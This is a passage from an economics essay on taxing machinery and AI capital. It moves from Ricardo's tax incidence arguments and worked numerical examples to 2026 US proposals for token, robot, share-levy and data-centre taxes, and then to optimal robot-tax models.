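If the state taxes only hatters' profits, hat-making pays less than other trades. Some hatters leave, and hats become scarcer and more expensive until the remaining hatters earn the usual rate of profit again. Customers therefore pay the tax. A tax on machines would work in a similar way, except that owners can escape it by going back to hand labour, so the price of the goods cannot rise above the cost of making them by hand.

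A hatter cannot avoid a tax on all profits by moving to another trade. Ricardo supposed that every manufacturer makes £1,000 in profit and owes £100 in tax. If all prices could rise, the hatter would make £1,100, pay £100 and keep £1,000, but this would buy only what £910 had bought before. If prices stayed the same, he would keep £900, so he would lose either way. Ricardo expected prices to end up unchanged, because more expensive goods would not sell abroad, and money would flow out of the country until prices fell again.

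If prices did rise, they would rise most for goods made with a lot of machinery. Ricardo compared two manufacturers who each have a capital of £10,000 and make £2,000 profit. One has £8,000 in buildings and machines and sells £4,000 of goods a year. The other has £2,000 in buildings and machines, spends most of his capital on things he uses up within the year, and sells £10,000 of goods. If each adds a £200 tax to his prices, the first man's prices rise by 5 per cent and the second man's by 2 per cent. Both men pay the same tax on the same capital, so the larger price rise does not penalize machinery, and a general profits tax gives neither of them a reason to replace machines with workers.

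Such a tax can still harm workers by reducing saving. Ricardo described a man with £1,000 a year who owes £100 in tax. If he lives on £900, the tax comes out of his income and leaves the country's capital intact. If he keeps spending £1,000, the tax comes out of his capital, and the funds that employ labour shrink. Ricardo thought most people would cut their spending to try to preserve their wealth. He made an exception for taxes on legacies, because an heir who receives £900 instead of £1,000 feels no need to save the difference.

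Ricardo did, however, favour a single large tax on capital to pay off Britain's huge war debt. He feared that the yearly taxes to pay the interest would eventually drive people and capital out of the country. A man with £10,000 who pays £100 of his £500 income towards the interest each year is in effect worth only £8,000, so he would be no poorer if he paid £2,000 once instead. Ricardo doubted that the country had the wisdom or the virtue to impose such a tax.

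### How taxes on workers encourage machinery

Adam Smith argued that a tax on wages would make employers pay higher wages, and that they would pass the cost on to their customers and landlords. Ricardo agreed that wages would rise, but not that employers could pass on the cost. He reasoned that the hatter, the clothier and the shoemaker buy one another's goods. If each could raise his prices by 10 per cent to recover the tax, each would be as well off as before, and nobody would have paid it. He concluded that "a tax on wages is in fact a tax on profits". *Adam Smith's theory of tax incidence* (Dome, 1998) treats this as Ricardo's main disagreement with Smith, who thought that taxes on produce, necessities, wages and profits fell at least partly on rent.

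The first step depends on the classical view of population. James Mill argued in *Elements of Political Economy* that if wages are just enough to keep up the number of workers, no tax can fall on the worker. Ricardo's Scottish critic David Buchanan objected that a worker who has received a fair wage cannot make his employer refund a tax on it. Ricardo replied that without a rise in pay there would soon be too few workers.

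Maxwell's complaint follows from Ricardo's own theory. A tax on wages or bread makes labour more expensive, and Ricardo held that more expensive labour leads owners to put more of their savings into machinery. He also held that when wages rise, goods made largely with machines become cheaper relative to other goods. If he was right, Parliament was encouraging the use of power looms by taxing what workers consumed and leaving the looms untaxed. Ricardo did not address this in his recorded reply to Maxwell.

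The weavers did not fit the theory. The state taxed their food for decades while their pay fell, so they must have borne much of the tax. Cutting the tax would have helped them directly, which makes Maxwell's second remedy look better than his first. The same is probably true of workers today, whose numbers do not depend on their pay.

In one passage, Ricardo came close to recommending a tax on what machinery produces. He wrote that the goods most fit for taxation were perhaps those a country makes with "peculiar facility", such as cotton goods if England had superior machinery. Competition among English merchants would keep the price low even for foreigners willing to pay much more. An export tax could raise the price, and foreigners would pay the whole tax. By the same reasoning, a country whose AI companies were far ahead could tax the services they sell abroad, but only until foreign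 companies caught up.

### A tax in Ricardo's example

The following calculation starts from Ricardo's figures but is not his own. In those figures, a machine worth £7,500 puts 300 of 520 men, each paid £25 a year, out of work and leaves the owner's profit at £2,000. Suppose that the machine instead raises his profit to £2,300. An annual tax of more than 4 per cent of the machine's value would exceed the extra £300, so he would not build it. All 520 men would keep their jobs, and the state would collect nothing. A single tax at the time of purchase would need to exceed £3,000, or 40 per cent of the price, to have the same effect, because £3,000 invested at 10 per cent brings in £300 a year.

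A tax on this machine can protect jobs or raise revenue, but not both. If the tax is only 3 per cent, the owner builds the machine and 300 men lose their jobs. The state collects £225 a year, enough to support only nine of them.

Taxing the owner's whole income would not be enough either. In Ricardo's original version, taking the entire net produce of £2,000 would let the state support only 80 of the 300 men. The other £5,500 in lost wages no longer exists, so the state cannot tax it. The owner would also have nothing to live on and no reason to stay in business.

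The money would achieve more as capital than as relief, because workers produce something to replace their wages, while relief is consumed without being replaced. If the state took £1,000 a year from the owner and lent it to employers to spend on wages, it would restore the £7,500 in seven and a half years. The owner would need fifteen years if he voluntarily saved £500 a year. Maxwell's speech of 1820 included a scheme of this type, in which the state would borrow money to settle unemployed weavers on the land, and the weavers would pay 10 or 12 per cent a year in return.

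The outcome changes completely if the machine is much more productive. Suppose 220 men with the machine can produce £16,500 of food and necessaries a year, after repairs, instead of £7,800.

| £ a year | No machine | Machine with a small gain | Machine with a large gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and necessaries produced | 15,000 | 7,800 | 16,500 |
| Wages | 13,000 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Net produce | 2,000 | 2,300 | 11,000 |
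| Lost from wages | 0 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Most the state can take and leave the owner £2,000 | 0 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Displaced men this would support | 0 | 12 | all 300 |

With the large gain, the state can pay every displaced man his old wage and still have £1,500 left. The same 300 men lose their jobs as before, so the number of jobs lost does not show whether a country can afford to compensate the displaced workers.

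Even then, compensation cannot start at once. The men lose their jobs at the start of the machine's first year, but its output is not ready until the end. In a closed economy there is no food for them in the meantime. If the state can borrow £7,500 abroad at 10 per cent, it can feed them and use the spare £1,500 a year to repay the loan in about seven years. The state also has to identify who receives the gain. If competitors build the same machine and prices fall, the £9,000 goes to customers, and the state will have to tax them to recover it.

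Under Sismondi's rule, the employer would have to keep supporting the 300 men at a cost of £7,500 a year. He would therefore turn down the machine with the small gain and build the one with the large gain, and the state would not need to know which was which. Sismondi does not seem to have claimed this advantage for his rule. The drawback is that employers who must support everyone they dismiss will be slow to hire.

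### Six predictions

The classical arguments yield six predictions about a tax on machines and its alternatives. Some are in Ricardo's text, and others are inferred from it.

1. *A tax on machines protects wages only where machinery reduces the demand for labour.* This is an inference. In the earlier example with ten tasks, a tax that kept out the machine doing twice as much as a worker would save workers 75 in wages, but keeping out the one doing twenty times as much would cost them 61. A low tax tends to stop the first kind and let the second through, because only a machine that saves little becomes unprofitable when its owner has to pay a little more. A high tax stops both.

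2. *The case for the tax fades as capital accumulates.* This is also an inference, from Ricardo's view that new savings would soon make good the lost wages. Once that has happened, the tax lowers output without keeping anyone in work. It should therefore be temporary. An owner who expects a tax to end may wait for that instead of giving up the machine, and such a delay is what Mill had in mind when he wrote of moderating the pace of change. "Soon" may be a long time, however, since wages in Britain took about forty years to recover. And if new savings go mostly into more machines, the case for the tax may not fade at all.

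3. *Taxes on profits slow accumulation or raise prices, so workers bear part of them.* Ricardo stated this. He thought that workers would pay only "a small part", through the lower demand for labour that every tax tends to cause. Over time it may not be small. An owner who makes 10 per cent on his capital and saves half of it sees his capital grow by 5 per cent a year. If a tax takes a fifth of his profit and he does not cut his spending, it grows by only 3 per cent, and after twenty years he has about a third less than he would have had. The loss to workers is smaller if owners cut their spending or if the state uses the money to employ people.

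4. *Taxes on rent do neither.* Ricardo stated that a tax on land rent cannot raise prices or discourage farming. Its extension to AI is an inference, which holds only as far as the state can distinguish rent from the return on chips, buildings and research. The claim about accumulation needs a qualification, because Ricardo also wrote that every tax tends to reduce the power to save. On the savings rates in Allen's model of the British economy, taking £100 from landlords would reduce saving by about £14, compared with £20 if the state took it from capitalists. A tax on rent is therefore less harmful to saving than one on profits, but not harmless.

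5. *A country that taxes alone loses capital.* Ricardo stated this about discouraging machinery, and he said much the same about heavy taxes in general, though he thought people were naturally reluctant to leave the country of their birth. Each pound that leaves employs nobody at home, but not all of the capital need leave. In his example, 520 men have work without the machine and 220 with it, so a tax that stopped the machine would still protect jobs on balance unless more than 58 per cent of the capital went abroad. The calculation leaves out the export markets that Britain would lose to countries with better machines.

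6. *Full compensation is possible only if total output has not fallen.* This is an inference, and it is too generous as it stands. On the farm where horses replaced fifty men, output rose, but what was left for people fell from 110 units to 65, so no tax could have made everyone as well off as before. The output that matters is what remains after the upkeep of whatever has replaced the workers. Gross domestic product already excludes the electricity that data centres buy, but it does not allow for the wearing out of their chips. A government deciding whether it can afford to compensate people who lose their jobs to AI would need to subtract that as well.

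## Present proposals for taxing AI capital

The ropemakers who petitioned Parliament in 1821 wanted it to tax a specific machine, but AI capital has many parts, and a government could tax any of them or what they produce. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from a water fee on data centres to a surcharge for each displaced worker. Most proposals that would affect the earnings of AI capital are versions of seven taxes.

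| Tax | Base | Who hands over the money | Declared aim | Classical category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Equipment that replaces workers | Firm that buys or uses it | Slowing adoption | Machine |
| Payroll-equivalent tax | Wages a firm saves by automating | Employer | Replacing revenue, slowing adoption | Machine |
| Compute tax | AI chips, or time on them | Chip buyer or cloud company | Replacing revenue | Machine |
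| Token tax | Number or value of tokens | AI company | Slowing adoption, paying for new jobs | Machine or consumption |
| Profit or windfall tax | All profit, or profit above a threshold | Company | Sharing gains | Profit, or rent if the threshold is right |
| Levy in shares | Ownership of the company | Company, by issuing shares | Sharing gains | Profit and rent together |
| Data-centre electricity tax | Kilowatt-hours | Data-centre operator | Paying for local costs | Machine |

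The last column is an inference from the classical texts. A tax falls on machines if an owner can avoid it by employing people instead. A tax on tokens can fall on machines or on consumption, depending on how the buyer uses them. A law firm that buys tokens to draft contracts is paying to run a machine, while a teenager who buys them to chat is consuming. A tax on a data centre's electricity is a tax on running the machines.

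### Robots and automated work

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, proposed a robot tax in 2017. He repeated the proposal in an August 2026 essay and extended it to AI tokens. According to *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026), Gates starts from a gap in American tax law. An employer pays payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually deduct the whole price of a robot at once. Maxwell made the same complaint about power looms in 1820.

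Gates wants a tax that would slow the move away from human labour "a little" and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. He accepts some inefficiency because he thinks critics overlook the value of work to individuals and society. He would exempt purely beneficial uses, such as making medicine cheaper. That exemption would be hard to write, since a hospital may cut its costs by replacing clerks with AI.

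Senator Bernie Sanders made similar proposals in a report that preceded his present bill. According to the Tax Foundation, a research group critical of such measures, he proposed excise taxes on automating technology and an end to full deductions for equipment. South Korea's "robot tax", often cited as a precedent, only changed a tax credit for automation.

A payroll-equivalent tax would charge the employer what the state used to collect on the wages of the people replaced. In the earlier example built on Ricardo's figures, a machine displaces 300 men who together earned £7,500 a year. At a rate of 15 per cent, its owner would owe £1,125 a year. As under Sismondi's rule, the machine that adds only £300 to his profit would no longer be worth building, but the one that adds £9,000 still would be. The state would have difficulty finding out whose wages a firm has saved.

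### Tokens

The most detailed token tax in Congress is in the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, which Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on 6 August 2026. Casar explained in *The American Prospect* that he chose tokens because AI companies already count them to bill their largest customers. The tax would fund a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants for jobs in fields such as house-building and child care.

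According to PRIA's summary, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to large models. They would pay the greater of 2 per cent of the market value of the tokens they process and 3 per cent of what they receive for AI services, including certain dealings with related companies. Both rates would rise once unemployment passes 5 per cent, on a measure that includes people who have given up looking for work.

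Despite its name, this would mostly be a tax on revenue. A company that sells $100 million of tokens at the market price would owe $2 million on the tokens and $3 million on the revenue, so it would pay the $3 million. The token calculation matters only when the tokens' market value is more than 1.5 times the company's revenue. A company that processes tokens worth $100 million but collects only $40 million, because it gives much of its service away, would owe $2 million instead of $1.2 million.

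Tying the tax rate to unemployment fits the classical prediction that the case for taxing machines fades once displaced workers have found other work. But such a rate would hardly have risen in response to the handloom weavers' decline, because they stayed in their trade as their pay kept falling. It would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI.

At its starting rates, the tax could not replace much of what governments collect from labour. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) cites an official estimate of $1.8 trillion in federal payroll taxes for 2026. A 3 per cent tax would need $600 billion of AI revenue a year to replace one per cent of that, or $18 billion.

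Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also proposed a token tax. Tom Steyer proposed one while running for governor of California, set at "a fraction of a cent" on each unit of data that large AI companies process. Unlike a percentage of value, a fixed charge per token doesn't fall when the price does. If a model costs $10 per million tokens, a tax of a thousandth of a cent per token doubles the price. If competition then brings the price before tax down to $1, the tax is ten times that price. Companies could also reduce the tax they owe under a fixed charge by redesigning their models to split text into fewer, longer tokens.

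### Profits and shares

An ordinary profits tax collects little from the companies that make the leading models. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. The profits are going to companies that supply chips and computing or distribute AI products. Ramzanali estimates that five of them received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Investors still value the model-makers highly because they expect large profits later. A government that wants a share of the gains can wait to tax those profits or take an ownership stake now.

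Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would mainly tax income and use. In September 2025 he proposed an AI Horizon Fund to help workers and suggested several ways for AI companies to pay into it. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), the bill he introduced on 24 September 2026 would tax digital advertising revenue, AI use as measured by the data generated, and AI firms' "excess profits". The tax on excess profits is a tax on rent only if the threshold for "excess" is at least the normal return.

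Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) proposes a fund that would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. The fund would support training and new businesses, and raise unemployment benefit to at least 75 per cent of previous pay for 26 weeks. The higher benefit is a compensating transfer much like the one the weavers sought, although their losses lasted decades. The presidents of two large unions, the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, endorsed the act.

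Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would give the government half the shares in each large AI company by making the company issue new ones. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government. The bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, chips, models or advanced robotics, although press reports have described it as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A company that also has other businesses would first have to separate its AI business.

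A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and appoint directors, who could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), a libertarian critique, objects to this control as much as to the tax. The fund could pay out 5 per cent of its value each year. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, which supports a levy in shares, puts the government's stake at $7 trillion, which would yield $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each American. Paying the $1,000 a month in Reason's headline would require a fund twelve times as large.

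The first levy resembles the one-time tax on capital that Ricardo proposed to pay off the war debt. It takes part of what owners already have, so they cannot reduce it by investing less afterwards. But the bill's second levy gives the government a matching share whenever the company issues more stock, so it falls on new investment.

Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after the first levy, the government owns half of it, and the company sells $20 billion of new shares to buy chips. If the chips are worth what they cost, the company is now worth $220 billion and the government's half is worth $110 billion. The new investors need shares worth the $20 billion they paid, which leaves the older private owners with $90 billion instead of $100 billion. The older owners would break even only if the chips were worth $40 billion. The company could avoid this loss by borrowing or by using its own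 profits, but a young company often has to sell shares to grow.

Some AI companies have also proposed forms of public ownership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested an American Equity Fund to distribute the gains from owning AI capital. OpenAI returned to the idea in a policy paper of April 2026, which also raised the possibility of higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and of new taxes on automated labour. These proposals fall short of supporting Sanders. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic replied when asked whether they backed the taxes and ownership schemes before Congress.

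### Data centres

Taxes on data centres have advanced furthest. By the summer of 2026, Virginia's lawmakers had approved a tax tied directly to data centres' use of electricity. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, believe it is the first such tax in America. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a federal version in August. It would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, and Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). A 20-megawatt centre running at full power all year would pay about $1.75 million.

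Revenue from Salinas's tax could go to public lands, affordable housing, waste clean-up and infrastructure, so the tax is mainly a charge for the burden on communities and does little for displaced clerks. Its effect also depends on what exactly is taxed. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on electricity used encourages efficient computing, whereas a tax on reserved capacity encourages steady demand, which is easier for a utility to plan for.

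Two other Democratic senators would begin by removing tax advantages. Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would stop companies deducting the full cost of a data centre's equipment in the first year. Ron Wyden's draft of 6 August would do the same and add a tax on operators' gross receipts, with priority for people AI has harmed.

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. PRIA lists no votes on Casar's bill and one co-sponsor added after its introduction, Ro Khanna of California. BillTrack50 (2026) lists no action on Sanders's bill after its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Neither his bill nor Kelly's had a co-sponsor in late September. All of these bills lapse on 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Unlike most AI regulation, tax bills can pass the Senate by a simple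 majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation.

### The opponents' case

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accepts that governments may need new revenue but opposes taxing the use of AI. Its *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* argues that a tax on tokens, computing or automation charges firms more the more they use AI to become productive. It adds that the cost would fall most heavily on small firms, which are behind in adopting AI and can least afford to pay. As with the tax on chip rentals considered earlier, this objection is persuasive only where competition keeps the price of AI close to its cost.

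ITIF compares a tax on computing to a tax on tractors during the agricultural revolution. The nearest classical equivalent of the tractor is Ricardo's example of farm horses, which shows that workers may not share in a larger crop.

ITIF's stronger argument concerns revenue. In its model, labour's share of income would have to fall from 57 to 52 per cent within one year for tax revenue to drop below the previous year's, and to about 21 per cent over a decade for revenue to keep weakening. This is good evidence against an imminent fiscal collapse, but the test is lenient, because revenue in a growing economy can rise every year and still fall behind the cost of pensions and unemployment benefits. If a state taxed wages at 30 per cent and other income at 15 per cent, a fall in labour's share from 57 to 52 per cent would cost it 0.75 per cent of national income every year.

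Other critics want to tax capital more heavily, but not through a tax on AI. Leddy quotes Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, who warn that a specific tax on AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope" and prefer a broad reform of capital taxation. The objections to Gates's original proposal were about growth. The former Treasury secretary Larry Summers called it "protectionism against progress" in 2017. The economist Robert Seamans added that taxing robots would reduce hiring and wages where they complement workers. The example with ten tasks supports Seamans's point, since extra machines raised wages as long as they took no further tasks from people.

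### What counts as a taxable machine

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, raised a practical objection with Bloomberg Government: "What counts as one robot?" He also doubted that anyone could identify one token. Four ordinary tools show how far each tax would reach.

| Tax on | Spreadsheet | Warehouse robot | Coding agent from an AI company | Model on a firm's own chips |
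|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | No | Yes | Only if software counts | Only if software counts |
| Wages saved | If it replaced clerks | If it replaced packers | If it replaced programmers | If it replaced staff |
| AI computing | No | Only its AI chips | Yes, through the supplier | Yes, when the firm buys chips |
| Token sales | No | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Profit | As part of profit | As part of profit | As part of profit | As part of profit |
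| Shares in AI companies | No | Its maker, if large enough | Its supplier, if large enough | Only if the firm is itself a large AI company |
| Data-centre electricity | Only in the cloud | Hardly | Yes | Only in a large data centre |

Spreadsheets took over work that clerks once did by hand, yet hardly anyone would now want to tax them. A tax on all labour-saving software would cover them, while a tax limited to AI would exempt a spreadsheet program until its maker added an AI assistant. Electricity taxes would have a stranger result, since they would apply to a spreadsheet run in the cloud but not to the same one run on a laptop. Faivre and Cen raise a similar doubt about search engines, whose results indirectly generate data for training AI models.

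Even warehouse robots, which seem like an easy case, are hard to define for tax purposes. Sanders's bill defines advanced robotics as mechanical systems that use AI to work at least partly independently of human control. A conveyor that follows a fixed program does not qualify, even if it replaces more packers than a robot does. A tax on each robot would also give owners a reason to divide or combine their equipment, since one machine with six arms can do the work of six machines.

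One firm may use a coding agent to dismiss half its programmers, while another uses it to let its programmers take on work they could not do before. If both buy the same number of tokens, they would pay the same token tax. Acemoglu's co-author Simon Johnson wants governments to steer firms towards AI that gives people new tasks, but the tax cannot do this because it does not distinguish between the two uses.

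*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) recommends a token tax, which is a surcharge on the use of models at the point of sale. This tax would miss a firm that runs a model on its own chips, because no sale takes place. Rep. Greg Casar's bill is meant to close this gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A firm that deploys such a model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

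To enforce that rule, officials would need to know what the firm would have spent on staff without the model. That may be clear when a company dismisses a hundred support workers and installs a model the next month. But a new competitor that never hired anyone has no earlier wage bill to compare with, so it could escape the tax while taking the first company's customers. A payroll-equivalent tax has the same flaw. Officials would also have to estimate the market value of tokens that nobody sold, perhaps from the prices of similar models.

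The tax bases that officials can measure most easily, such as electricity and profit, don't show whether a worker lost a job. A government that wants to slow displacement must therefore either tax helpful uses of AI along with harmful ones or judge each employer's reasons for using it. A government that only wants revenue has an easier task because it can tax all companies' profits without defining AI.

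## When optimal tax models favour a tax on robots or AI

The standard economic argument against taxing machines follows from a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. The theorem assumes that a government can tax each kind of worker separately, which governments hardly ever do. Since 2017, several groups have dropped that assumption and calculated the best tax on robots or AI. They use optimal tax models, in which a government chooses the taxes that best serve a stated aim while people and firms respond in their own interest. Most of their rates fall between zero and about 5 per cent of a robot's price.

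### Why production efficiency rules out a robot tax

Production is efficient when rearranging inputs cannot yield more of one good without yielding less of another. Suppose a warehouse can pack 1,000 boxes with £100 of labour or £90 of robot time. A 20 per cent tax on robots raises their cost to £108, so the warehouse switches to labour. The state collects nothing, and the country uses £10 more of its resources to pack the same boxes.

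Diamond and Mirrlees accepted that governments have to rely on taxes that distort people's choices, such as taxes on wages. They showed that a government should still not tax the goods that firms buy from one another, as long as it can tax each final good and each kind of labour at its own rate. Costinot and Werning (2018) explain in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that such a government can redistribute income without distorting production. To help packers, it can cut the tax on their wages and raise the tax on engineers' wages, and the country keeps the £10. Robots are among the goods that firms buy from one another, so the best tax on them is zero for such a government.

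Korinek and Lockwood distinguish AI that people buy as a final service from AI that firms use as productive capital, and the theorem is an objection only to taxing the second. A value-added tax already falls mainly on the first, because firms can usually reclaim the tax on what they buy.

In practice, an income tax applies the same schedule to everyone. The tax office can see that two people each earn £30,000, but not that one is a packer working full time and the other an engineer working half the week. Even if it could, voters might not accept different tax rates for people with the same income. A robot tax can be useful because the government cannot tax each type of worker differently, as the assumption requires.

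### How a robot tax can narrow wage gaps

Suppose routine workers earn £10 an hour and engineers earn £20. There are equal numbers of each, and everyone can work up to 40 hours a week and values an hour of free time at £5. The government wants to make the routine workers as well off as possible.

If the government could tax people by occupation, it could take £200 a week from the engineer, however much she worked, and both would have £600. With an ordinary income tax, she can avoid paying by working only 20 hours. She then earns £400, like the routine worker, and qualifies for the same support. She values the other 20 hours of free time at £100, so to keep her working full time, the government has to leave her at least £100 better off than the routine worker.

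If robots replace routine workers but make engineers more productive, a tax on robots raises the routine wage, say to £11.10, and lowers the engineer's to £18.50. The engineer then needs 24 hours to earn what a routine worker earns in 40, so her two choices differ by only 16 hours, and the government has to leave her only £80 better off. The table leaves out the revenue from the robot tax.

| £ a week | No redistribution | Tax by occupation | Income tax only | Income tax and robot tax |
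|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine worker's pay | 400 | 400 | 400 | 444 |
| Engineer's pay | 800 | 800 | 800 | 740 |
| Transfer to the routine worker | 0 | 200 | 150 | 108 |
| Routine worker ends up with | 400 | 600 | 550 | 552 |
| Engineer ends up with | 800 | 600 | 650 | 632 |

The robot tax reduces total pay by £16 but leaves the routine worker £2 better off. The engineer loses £18, so few governments would want to go this far. A smaller tax offers a better trade-off between output and equality, because the first slight move away from robots barely reduces output but already narrows the pay gap. This is why the optimal robot tax in a model can be above zero but still low.

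The argument also requires robots to affect the two wages differently. If the engineer were just a routine worker who worked twice as fast, a robot tax would change both wages in the same proportion, and she would still need only 20 hours to match the routine worker's pay. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) traces both parts of this argument to earlier work. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that production efficiency remains the best policy when workers differ only in how much they produce. Hisahiro Naito showed in 1999 that production efficiency may not be the best policy when different kinds of workers are imperfect substitutes for each other.

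### A tax that lasts until older workers retire

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles put this argument into a model with overlapping generations. People choose a routine or non-routine occupation before they start work and cannot switch later. Training is harder for some than for others. Robots, which here include any input that replaces routine workers and complements non-routine workers, become cheaper every decade. The model matches the US pay gap between the two occupations and the share of people in each. Under the existing tax system, cheaper robots greatly increase inequality and make routine workers worse off.

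The best plan taxes robots at 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the decade from 2028 and 0.6 per cent in the decade from 2038. The tax then falls to zero, once everyone who was working in 2018 has retired. American law after the 2017 tax reform taxed robots at an effective rate of 1.8 per cent, which is below the best rate for the first decade, close to it for the second and above it for the third. Earlier calculations, published by the economics site VoxEU, put the best rates at 7, 3 and 1 per cent.

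The tax ends because people choosing an occupation respond to different incentives from people already in one. An engineer deciding whether to work fewer hours considers her hourly wage, which a robot tax can change. A young person deciding whether to train compares each occupation's after-tax income with the cost of the training. The government can set those incomes through the income tax, so it gains nothing by distorting production with a robot tax as well. It also wants to be less generous to future routine workers, to encourage the young to train for other work.

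Hand weaving is an example of what the government would be trying to avoid, because newcomers kept entering the trade while its pay collapsed. A tax on power looms that held up weavers' pay would probably have attracted even more recruits, unless they had known the tax was temporary.

Young people would have to believe in that end date, but they would have reason to doubt it. In 2048, some people will again be in routine jobs they cannot leave, and the government could then help them by taxing robots again. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles therefore assume that the government can bind itself in advance, which legislatures can rarely do.

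Their case for the tax differs from Bill Gates's, which was that it would replace the payroll taxes lost when routine jobs disappear. In this model, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so there is no shortfall to cover. The model also has no unemployment, whereas AI's early effects in America seem to have been more on young workers' jobs than on their pay. Many of these workers would count as trapped in the model because they have already trained, but trapped workers in it keep working for lower pay, so it cannot represent a graduate who fails to find a first job.

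### Rates based on measured wage effects

Costinot and Werning wanted a tax rate that did not depend on a detailed model of what robots do. They divide the economy into an old technology, which covers most production, and a new one, such as making robots. The government can tax the new technology as it likes but must apply the same income tax to all workers. To set the tax on robots, it mainly needs to know how much one more robot changes wages at each level of pay. Once it knows that, it doesn't need to know how robots and workers share the tasks.

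"Robots, Trade, and Luddism" derives three formulas for the best tax, which roughly equals the harm from the extra inequality caused by one more robot, valued in money, as a share of the robot's price. The paper applies the formula that requires no judgement about how much more a pound is worth to a poor worker than to a rich one. With Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of the effect of robots on American wages, this formula gives a tax of 1 to 3.7 per cent. The same method gives a tariff on Chinese imports of only 0.03 to 0.11 per cent. Robots and Chinese imports had similar effects on wages, but robots made up a much smaller part of the economy, so each pound spent on them widened pay gaps more.

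The journal version of the paper gives the same range. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, quotes Iván Werning as saying that supporters of a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The rate is low partly because income tax already redistributes, so the robot tax only has to add to it.

Costinot and Werning also show that better robots can justify a lower tax. In an economy where the government cares only about the worst-off and cheaper machines increase inequality, the best tax falls as the machines improve. Arnaud Costinot told Dizikes that once an economy has a great many robots, an additional one matters "less and less for inequality". The result comes from a deliberately simple case, and the two economists say only that the tax may fall. They add that a government with the right taxes in place should always welcome technical progress, so inequality gives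 it no new reason to discourage invention.

Applying the formula to AI would require estimates that the first studies do not provide. Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures are for industrial robots. If AI left relative wages unchanged, as the Danish study of chatbots might suggest, the formula would give a tax of zero.

Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) models three occupations instead of two: routine workers, non-routine cognitive workers such as engineers, and non-routine manual workers such as cleaners. Pay varies within each occupation, and people can choose their occupation. In this model, the optimal robot tax is at most 1 per cent and raises welfare only slightly.

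The third group helps explain why the rate is so low. Suppose engineers earn £50,000, machine operators £30,000 and cleaners £20,000. A robot tax that raises operators' pay narrows their gap with engineers but widens their gap with cleaners. A government that cares most about cleaners may therefore see little benefit in the tax, or may even prefer to subsidise robots.

### When AI replaces better-paid workers

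Robots mostly replaced low- and middle-paid workers. AI can do the work of programmers and lawyers, so it may narrow pay gaps at first. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) examines what this implies. In its model, which has cognitive and manual workers, more traditional capital, such as machines and buildings, raises cognitive pay relative to manual pay, and more AI lowers it.

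As long as cognitive workers earn more than manual workers, the government faces the same problem as with the engineer in the earlier example. A cognitive worker could work less, earn a manual worker's income and receive the support meant for him. If AI lowers her wage from £20 to £15 an hour and his stays at £10, she needs almost 27 hours instead of 20 to match his pay. AI narrows the wage gap even without redistribution through taxes, so the best policy is to subsidise AI and tax traditional capital.

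The result reverses if AI becomes good enough to push cognitive pay below manual pay. Suppose cognitive pay falls to £8 an hour and manual pay rises to £12. The government now wants to help cognitive workers, who earn £320 a week, but a manual worker could earn the same amount in under 27 hours and claim the same support. A tax on AI raises cognitive pay relative to manual pay, so the manual worker would have to work longer to match a cognitive worker's earnings. The best policy is now to tax AI and subsidise traditional capital and manual work. A universal basic income would change neither result, because it goes to everyone and does not affect relative wages.

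Growiec and colleagues say the turning point comes when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. This doesn't quite match their model, in which nobody can change jobs and the sign of the tax depends on which group has to be discouraged from imitating the other. Programmers retraining as plumbers would still be a useful sign that relative pay had shifted a long way. But if many of them retrained, cognitive workers would become scarcer and manual workers more plentiful, which would narrow the pay gap and weaken the case for the tax.

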